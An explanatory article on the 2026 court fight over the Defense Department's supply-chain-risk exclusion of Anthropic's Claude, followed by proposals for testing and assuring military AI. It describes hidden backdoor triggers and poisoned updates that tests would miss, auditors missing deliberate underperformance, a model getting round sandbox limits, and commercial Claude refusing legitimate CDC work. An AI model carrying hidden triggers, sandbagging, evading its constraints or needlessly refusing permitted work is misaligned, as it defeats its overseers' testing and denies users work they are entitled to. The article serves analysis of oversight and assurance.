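Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the model available for "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 and ordered Claude off its systems. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in court. In August a federal judge in California set it aside under one statute, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under another. Much of the argument concerned what Anthropic could do to the model and whether the department would notice.

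### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the August ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits applied throughout, but the other terms were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

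In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Operational testers could check that claim. Amodei also objected to mass surveillance, partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which testers could check too. But Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and testing Claude would not address that concern. The company added that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have changed its position.

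The department held that the president and the officials under him decide how to fight, and that a supplier has no say in which lawful operations they conduct. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

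Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation in a post that also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the formal determination on March 3, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Claude within 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, continued the talks and sent him new contract language on March 4 with the comment "I think we are very close here".

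Hegseth relied on two statutes that allow the department to exclude a supplier whose information technology poses a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. It covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies. Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Judge Gregory Katsas explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that only his court, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in Washington, may review exclusions under the 2018 act. Anthropic therefore had to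 bring two cases.

### How the department tested Claude

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the department's tests in a sworn declaration that Judge Lin summarised. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the department and outside cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations. The evaluators test the model with prompts that mimic real applications and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

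According to Ramasamy, after deployment Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also cannot change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so any change means training a new model, which the department tests again and deploys when it chooses. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behavior.

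If this account is right, the version in use is the version the department tested, and the vendor cannot replace it overnight or switch it off the way SpaceX can switch off Starlink. Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the department would know if the account were wrong, and its lawyers did not contradict it and relied on Ramasamy's description of the tests in one of their own arguments. The Northern District of California order establishes who ran the tests and roughly what they involved, but it does not show how thorough they were, because it includes no number of prompts, pass mark or score.

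Tests like these should find refusals that affect ordinary military work. Suppose a new version of Claude Gov refused one in 50 requests to help plan a strike. Evaluators who sent 200 such requests would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one refusal. They could also compare versions to catch a jump in refusals like the one Weidener and colleagues found in commercial Claude models. But they would almost certainly miss behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

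The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's mission. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was dissatisfied with the fix. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's restrictions can stop legitimate government work. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, a different version with fewer safeguards. Refusals are also easy to notice because the user sees them.

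### What the department feared

Michael explained the department's reasoning in a four-page memo on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with biases or backdoors that it might not know about.

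Michael thought the risk had grown during the negotiations. He cited Anthropic's insistence on limits stricter than the law, its statements to the press and two episodes. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations, while Judge Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions.

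In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

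A commander could reasonably dislike both episodes. Calling a supplier during an operation takes time the unit may not have, and a supplier that asks questions might later refuse. But Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop the operation.

The department's main worry then changed. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk in model updates. In the final briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned", or had altered to reflect its own moral and policy judgements.

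Judge Lin took this change as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. A more charitable reading is that the department learned how Anthropic delivered its models and kept the part of its concern that still applied. That part is also the one that tests are worst at ruling out.

### What the parties argued about testing

Anthropic answered that it had no means of interfering and that the department would see any change before relying on it. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company denied in its opening brief in Washington that there was any "kill switch". In California, Anthropic relied on Ramasamy's evidence that the department tries out each new model on its intended tasks.

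The government replied that AI is "opaque", so testers would find it hard to detect an unapproved change in a new model. Lawfare's account of the California hearing describes a concern that undisclosed guardrails, built to serve the company's private view of morality, could endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic's own *Sleeper Agents* experiment with planted triggers supports the claim that such changes are hard to detect. But Judge Lin found that the government had introduced no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. Such evidence would have given the government's case only limited support, because every vendor of large models could plant a trigger in the same way.

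One of the government's concessions is also hard to reconcile with the fear of poisoning. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department assured the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. One of the behaviours planted in *Sleeper Agents* was writing code with security holes, so a poisoned model could do harm this way. However, the government also said it could forbid this use by other means.

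The judges in Washington asked the parties whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates, according to the law firm Jones Walker. At the hearing on May 19, Katsas was willing to set aside the question of a kill switch, but said the department would still have a concern because the model "is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

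Both descriptions fit every large language model, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, put more weight on trust. Axios reported that she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Her concern was what Anthropic would openly demand in the future, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the current model.

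### The ruling in California

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She decided the case without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered. For the claims about the designation, she asked whether the administrative record, the papers behind the department's decision, could justify that decision.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read it as a law against covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She thought a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms, and that to hold otherwise would be "breathtakingly broad".

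She wrote that the record contained no discussion of the ability of the department and its contractors to examine each model before deployment, and no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. Because the department would decide when to deploy future models, she saw no emergency that could excuse excluding the company without a prior hearing.

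These findings concern what the department had recorded and argued. They do not establish that its tests would catch a well-hidden function. Elsewhere in the Northern District of California order, Judge Lin accepted that many suppliers of defence software could try to add unwanted functions through an update without anyone detecting them. The two passages are consistent, and neither gave a reason to single out Anthropic. If the tests are good enough, the department had not explained its fear, and if they are not, the same weakness in testing applies to many other vendors.

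A defender of the department could object that a vendor that has publicly opposed a use may pose a greater risk than a silent competitor with the same ability, because it has a motive to prevent that use and the competitor may not. Judge Lin considered a version of this argument and thought the department had not explained why a company that bargained openly would turn to secret sabotage. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would make little sense if it hoped to control operations through its model.

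Her other grounds had less to do with testing. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would do, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

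She doubted that officials believed their own warnings. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. Michael sent his hopeful email the day after the determination. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the department, was deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. An agency can want a tool for one purpose and distrust it for another, but the memo had called the risk from the company "unacceptable".

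Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the department could still stop buying Claude and choose another vendor.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

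Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk can exist if "any person", not just an adversary, might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and thereby "deny" some use of it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, gives the dictionary meanings the majority used for these verbs. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

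Katsas noted in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions in Claude. The company has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, for example, and trains it to follow a set of principles that Anthropic calls a constitution. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

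Anthropic had argued that it could not access a model once it was deployed. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department, in a line Bot Mutiny quotes, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good answer to the idea that the department can protect itself by keeping an old version for ever. Doing so would also defeat the department's 30-day rule for new models.

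The department can examine a new version of Claude before accepting it, but finding a problem does not give it a model that will do the work. If testers found that the new version refused a fifth of requests about air strikes, the department could keep the older version, ask Anthropic for changes or buy from someone else. A military that depends on one supplier's next model therefore has reason to care about that supplier's policies, however good its testers are. This is clearly a reason to choose a different vendor, but it is harder to say whether it is also a reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work for the department.

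The majority left that judgement largely to Hegseth. According to CCIA, the majority held that courts owe the department "more deference" on national security assessments. It reasoned that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor.

The constitutional claims failed too. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. As for due process, the statute lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgent. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it had not received the determination until March 19. The majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic then replied and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on June 3.

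Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. In the definition, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Henderson thought the surrounding terms narrowed the word to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also argued from the law's history that Congress had not aimed it at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

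Fifteen outside groups, including retired senior officers and employees of Anthropic's competitors, filed briefs for the company in the case. A fellow of the America First Policy Institute filed the only one for the government. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that brief argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor never intends sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

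On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, also list the case as ongoing in November. Judge Lin's decision does not lift the exclusion under section 4713, which stands unless the court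 changes its ruling.

### Two definitions of the same risk

The statutes use the same term and many of the same words, but they differ where it mattered for Anthropic.

| | Section 3252, before Judge Lin | Section 4713, before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
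| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the information on them |

Suppose the vendor of the drone tool openly trains it not to mark ambulances. Under section 3252, as Judge Lin read it, the vendor is not an adversary and has not subverted anything. Under section 4713, as the majority read it, the vendor is a person who has arranged the tool's design so that it declines to perform a function. If the vendor had secretly trained the tool to ignore trucks with a certain symbol, both statutes would probably apply. If the tool failed to find vehicles in snow, probably neither would apply, because nobody arranged the failure.

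On the majority's reading, many products with safety limits could meet the definition. The statute still requires the agency head to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. How much this protects a vendor depends on how closely courts examine the finding. Judge Lin wanted to see the alternatives the department had considered, while the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break.

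### Law, fact and trust

On the narrower definition, the two courts hardly disagreed. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The sharpest legal disagreement was within the D.C. Circuit panel, between Henderson and her two colleagues, over a single verb. Better test data would not have resolved it, just as it would not settle whether a drone tool should mark ambulances.

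The courts also differed over free speech and fair process, which the definitions don't explain, since the same Constitution applied in both. They differed partly because they reviewed different acts. Judge Lin considered the posts in which Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under the 2018 act. But they also disagreed about why the department had acted. Judge Lin pointed to passages in Michael's memo where the risk "escalated" as Anthropic spoke to the press. The D.C. Circuit majority saw the department as a customer that had failed to get a contract term it considered essential.

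Testing could settle, or nearly settle, some of the factual disputes. By the end, nobody claimed that Anthropic could access a model once it was deployed. Testing could also measure whether Claude Gov refuses lawful military tasks. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on the department. Katsas emphasised the restrictions that the company trains into Claude. Both can be right, because the contractual restrictions are separate from the trained ones. Evaluators could find out how far the trained restrictions extend by giving Claude Gov a few hundred realistic requests in each area of work, including the two areas that the contract prohibited.

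Whether the department could detect a deliberate, hidden change in a new version is also a factual question, but the California case produced little evidence on it. Ramasamy described the tests, and the government said the technology was opaque. An experiment in which one team planted changes in a model and the department's evaluators looked for them would have given the judge more evidence than either statement.

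The remaining question was whether Anthropic would do such a thing. The department focused on the company's strong moral views, its public quarrel with its customer and its control over how each new model is trained. Judge Lin gave more weight to two years of praised service, respectful negotiations and limits that the company had never concealed. A clean test result should barely change either opinion, because a model with a well-hidden trigger would also pass.

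The government's lawyers wrote that the department feared secret alteration of Claude regardless of the department's contractual rights. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic. The "all lawful uses" clause would have given the department a promise it could enforce if Anthropic later openly refused to support an operation. The clause offers much less protection against a vendor that intends to deceive, since such a vendor could readily sign it.

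## What can be added to testing

A military can add about a dozen measures to its tests, including the "all lawful uses" clause. Some provide evidence that tests cannot, and others limit the damage when a test misses something. The effects of these measures are clearer with a tool that drafts options for a command staff than with the drone tool, because the drafting tool's mistakes are harder to count.

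### An assurance case for an options tool

Suppose a divisional headquarters wants an AI tool that reads supply reports and drafts options for moving and supplying the division's units. Officers review the drafts, and the commander chooses. An assurance case for this tool would start with a claim narrow enough to defend: until 31 March, officers at this headquarters can safely use version 4 to draft supply and movement options. Four smaller claims would support it.

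| Claim | Evidence | Argument that the evidence holds in use |
|---|---|---|
| Most drafts are workable | Experienced officers judged 282 of 300 drafts workable | The test problems came from the division's own recent exercises |
| Officers catch the unworkable drafts | They caught 34 of the 40 bad drafts that testers planted | The same officers will use the tool, with as much time for each draft |
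| The tool cannot send orders | Testers tried 500 times to make it send one, and the network blocked every attempt | The block is outside the model, so it does not depend on what the model does |
| The system in use is the one that testers examined | A daily check compares the model, instructions and tools with the test record, and the software wipes the tool's memory each night | Any mismatch locks the tool |

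The argument in the second row is the weakest. In the exercise, officers had 15 minutes for each draft. In a war they might have two minutes, and nobody has tested how many bad drafts they would catch in that time.

The weakness matters because the number of seriously flawed drafts that reach the commander depends on both of the first two claims. If 6% of drafts are unworkable and officers miss 15% of those, about 0.9% of all drafts reach the commander with a serious flaw. At 40 drafts a day, that is about one every three days. If hurried officers miss half, it is more than one a day. The calculation also assumes that the tool's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The case adds no evidence by itself, but it shows that the headquarters should next repeat the test with planted drafts at wartime speed.

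A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe and treated the case as paperwork. A reviewer who has no stake in approval and tries to find flaws in the argument provides some protection against this.

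### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public evidence cannot support a broad claim that an AI agent is fit for command and control. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might support as methods improve. Here they are applied to a version of the options tool that uses several agents and keeps its memory:

| Claim | What it would mean for the options tool | Main difficulty |
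|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | Officers trust it only for supply and movement in one region | An enemy keeps changing the conditions |
| Correct steps | Reviewers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final draft looks sound | Checking every step is slow |
| Enforced constraints | Software checks consequential actions against rules before they happen | A commander's aims are vaguer than a rule |
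| Discrimination | Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs | Slow change can look normal |
| Diagnosis | They can trace the change to a memory or data source, and judge whether it was warranted | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
| Correction | When an officer withdraws a false report, every plan based on it changes in time | Copies may already have spread |
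| Composition | Testers confirm results for single agents in the whole group, and explain any differences | There are many possible combinations |
| Interfaces | Testers can observe and describe what the agents pass to one another | Agents compose these messages as they run |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread | A well-formed falsehood passes most checks |
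| Emergence | Testers detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The first claim is adapted from driverless cars, whose developers declare the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle and then sample tests from that range. For the second, another AI model could read the agent's record and mark its mistakes. Richard and colleagues would use such AI judges to decide what people should look at, rather than to certify a system. They cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions alone, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

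For the ninth claim, testers can plant a fault at one handoff, such as a wrong fuel figure, and follow it through the group. They can choose faults from a published list of 14 ways that groups of agents fail. Many of these methods are new, and nobody has validated them in military command.

None of the ten claims covers whether officers can supervise the tool, which was the weakest part of the case above. Richard and colleagues left supervision out because gathering evidence on it requires experiments with people. Those experiments also need a stable system, since nobody can judge whether officers trust a tool the right amount without knowing how well it performs.

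### Evidence with an expiry date and an owner

For uncertainty that remains, Richard and colleagues propose that test evidence should expire and that someone should be responsible for whatever could not be shown. An authority would then have to keep deciding whether to field the system. For the options tool, the evidence might expire on 31 March, or earlier if the division moves to another region or the vendor supplies a new model. A named general would be responsible for the risk that hurried officers miss bad drafts, and would have the authority to stop the tool.

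An expiry date helps when test evidence becomes outdated although nobody has declared a change. Each expiry requires a new round of tests, and the date works only if the tool stops when it is reached. An owner under pressure might sign an extension instead. Choosing the conditions for retesting is also partly guesswork, because researchers have not established how much change in behaviour should trigger a new test.

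### Fielding in stages

A headquarters can also begin with limited real use and watch it closely. At first the tool drafts options that nobody acts on, while officers plan as before and testers compare the tool's options with the officers' plans. One headquarters then uses the tool for a month before the others get it.

If one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a headquarters producing 40 drafts a day would produce an average of 1.2 such drafts in the first month, while 50 headquarters starting at once would produce 60. Staged fielding therefore limits the early harm even when it fails to reveal the fault. The first headquarters has about a 70% chance of producing at least one bad draft that month, but if officers recognise only half of them, the chance that anyone notices one is about 45%.

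Software companies release updates in stages. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company then introduced staged releases for that kind of update. For a military, the drawback is that other headquarters wait longer for software that may help them. The first headquarters may also be unlike the rest, and a quiet month there will not reveal a trigger that an enemy is saving for an attack.

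### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring addresses conditions and changes that testers did not foresee. One design compares each week's behaviour with recent weeks and raises an alarm if it changes too much. But if the alarm sounds at a five-point change and the share of bad drafts rises by one point a week, a fifth of drafts may be bad before it sounds. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend also keeping a fixed reference. Their "frozen twin" is a copy of the system as it was when approved, which periodically receives some of the same requests as the system in use. If the two increasingly disagree, accumulated memory is a likely cause, though the system in use may be correct.

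Officers' decisions also need monitoring. A 99% approval rate could mean that the tool's drafts are excellent or that officers have stopped reading them. Recording which drafts officers reject, and why, gives some indication of which is true. Planting a few bad drafts and seeing whether officers catch them is more reliable.

The main objection to monitoring is that it finds failures after they have done harm. If a system produces a list of targets, people may already be dead when the first report of a failure arrives, and in a war it may be impossible to establish what happened. Monitoring is a good substitute for further tests only where people can see and undo early mistakes.

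Incident reports can record problems that automatic monitors miss, provided people feel safe writing them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Someone also has to act on a report in time, which the Army failed to do with the Israeli data on the Patriot's clock.

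### Limits on what the tool may do

A headquarters can let the options tool read fuel reports but require an officer's approval before it reserves a convoy. Software outside the model checks each proposed action against a written rule and blocks any that break it. A block that works will stop the action whatever the tool's goals are and whether or not it classifies the situation as a test, so limits are one of the few measures that also help against a hidden trigger.

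These rules help only with actions, so a rule about convoys would not catch a draft plan that sends a brigade down a mined road. Rules also stop some legitimate work, and a capable model may get round them, as Mythos 5.2 sometimes did in the British sandbox tests. The evaluations of such constraints that Richard and colleagues describe have covered few operating conditions.

### Retests after an update

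The most direct way to deal with a changed system is to retest it, and the cost depends on which changes require retesting. American medical device regulation sorts changes by letting a manufacturer submit a change control plan, which states in advance which modifications it may make and how it will check them. Under a similar plan, the options tool's vendor might update its road maps every week after an automatic check, while a new model would go through the full tests.

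The whole group should also need approval again when an agent is added, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. Richard and colleagues quote the warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A plan can reduce the number of full retests, but someone has to judge beforehand which changes are minor, and that judgement can easily be wrong for trained models.

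### How aviation uses evidence about construction

Aviation regulators consider how engineers built critical flight software as well as how it performs in tests, because no feasible test could show a failure rate of one in a billion. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Thirty of them require checking by someone independent of the developer.

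Engineers write down each requirement and trace it to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must also account for code that serves no requirement. In ordinary software, this gives a reviewer a chance of noticing a planted function that no test would set off. In a trained model, nobody can say which numbers carry out which requirement, so a reviewer cannot pick out the ones that serve none.

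Defence agencies can adopt part of the approach by asking for records of the training data, the instructions given to the people or models that graded answers, and every later round of training. Lugo and Davis describe an AI bill of materials, which adds dataset sources and training settings to a list of software components. Such records could show that the vendor trained the options tool never to propose moving fuel through a certain port, though they would be less useful if the vendor falsified them.

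Good records do not make up for a bad requirement either. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX was doing what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### What vendors can be asked to reveal

Of the measures aimed at vendors, disclosure takes the least effort. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies buying language models to request the vendor's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks or test scores. Agencies may also ask which outputs the vendor's safety filters restrict and what the vendor changed to satisfy foreign governments. They must give users a way to report outputs that break the administration's rules on truthfulness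 and neutrality.

The memo covers the military departments but exempts national security systems, for which it only encourages agencies to follow its rules. It would probably cover an assistant for travel forms, and it would not cover the options tool. Disclosure helps when an honest vendor knows about a refusal, but a vendor that has hidden something will leave it off the disclosure form.

Testers with access to the model and its training records have a better chance of finding what a vendor omits, as the earlier experiment with a hidden objective suggested. Vendors object that a model's internal numbers are their most valuable secret and that anyone who stole them could run the model. Civilian rules largely accommodate this objection. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding those numbers where practicable. A June 2026 draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA),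 which runs government-wide contracts, would exempt vendors from disclosing them, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

As a compromise, cleared outside auditors could examine the model on the vendor's premises and give the military their findings without taking a copy. Government institutes such as UK AISI already test models before release. Audits need scarce specialists, and auditors paid by the vendor may hesitate to upset it. Even capable auditors can miss a well-hidden behaviour, as happened in AISI's contest over deliberate underperformance. The military could measure how often auditors miss such behaviours by asking them to examine some models in which another team has planted hidden behaviours.

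### Fixed copies and second suppliers

If the government holds its own copy of a model, the vendor cannot alter it or switch it off. Anthropic says Claude Gov already works this way. A fixed copy needs secure computers and people to run them. Any trigger already in the model also remains there, and the model becomes outdated.

A buyer may have a copy of a model without the right to change it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an August 2025 guide to help the Defense Department's contracting officers negotiate rights in AI systems. The department wants to be able to maintain and upgrade these systems, if necessary without the original developer. It learned the need for this when missing rights to technical data limited the services' plans for maintaining older equipment, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. If the division had the right to retrain the options tool, it might be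 able to remove an unwanted refusal itself, though it would need to test the retrained model again.

A second supplier protects the department if a vendor leaves or refuses. Google, for example, declined to seek further work on Project Maven after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock" and that it reached agreements with other AI companies about two months after the order to stop using Claude.

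But the second model has its own unknown faults and design choices, and testing it costs about as much as testing the first. Two models are also a weaker check on each other than they appear. If each gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.01% of requests. If half of each model's failures are shared, both will fail on 0.5%, fifty times as many. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same few models can fail together for the same reason.

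Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act also bars the department from buying or using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources. It allows waivers for research and some national security work, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### What a contract can require

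GSA's draft clause shows how a contract could deal with changes to a model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that contractors would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and let the agency try the new one alongside the old. They would have seven days to report a change that they found had weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful, and 72 hours to report a supplier that they knew had broken the rules. The government could run its own automated tests without revealing the questions, which would make it harder for a vendor to prepare a model for them.

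The clause would forbid a model to refuse work because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but it could not require the vendor to retrain the model. It would therefore override a limit written in a usage policy, but might leave the same limit in place if it came from training. GSA published the clause in June 2026 as a draft for comment and intended it for purchases through its own contracts.

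The Defense Department has moved faster on usage rights than on notice of changes. Its January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, Lawfare reports. The commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that this shifts risk management from vendors to the government. If a vendor can no longer forbid uses for which its model is unreliable, the department has to find out for itself where the model is unreliable.

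All such terms depend on somebody noticing a breach. They oblige an honest vendor to report and give the military a remedy against a vendor it catches breaking them. Notice periods must also be long enough for testing, so 30 days is too short for a six-week retest.

### What Congress has required

The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the department to build some of these measures into its procedures. Section 1533 orders a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models (ETO AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The framework must include test procedures, requirements for documenting how developers built a model, and time periods for validating it. The documentation could provide something like aviation's process evidence, and the time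 periods could provide something like an expiry date, though the law leaves the details to the team. The department may also rely on other agencies' assessments to avoid repeating every test.

The law set a deadline of June 1, 2026, for creating the team and gives it until June 1, 2027, to finish the framework. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, and brief Congress after each step.

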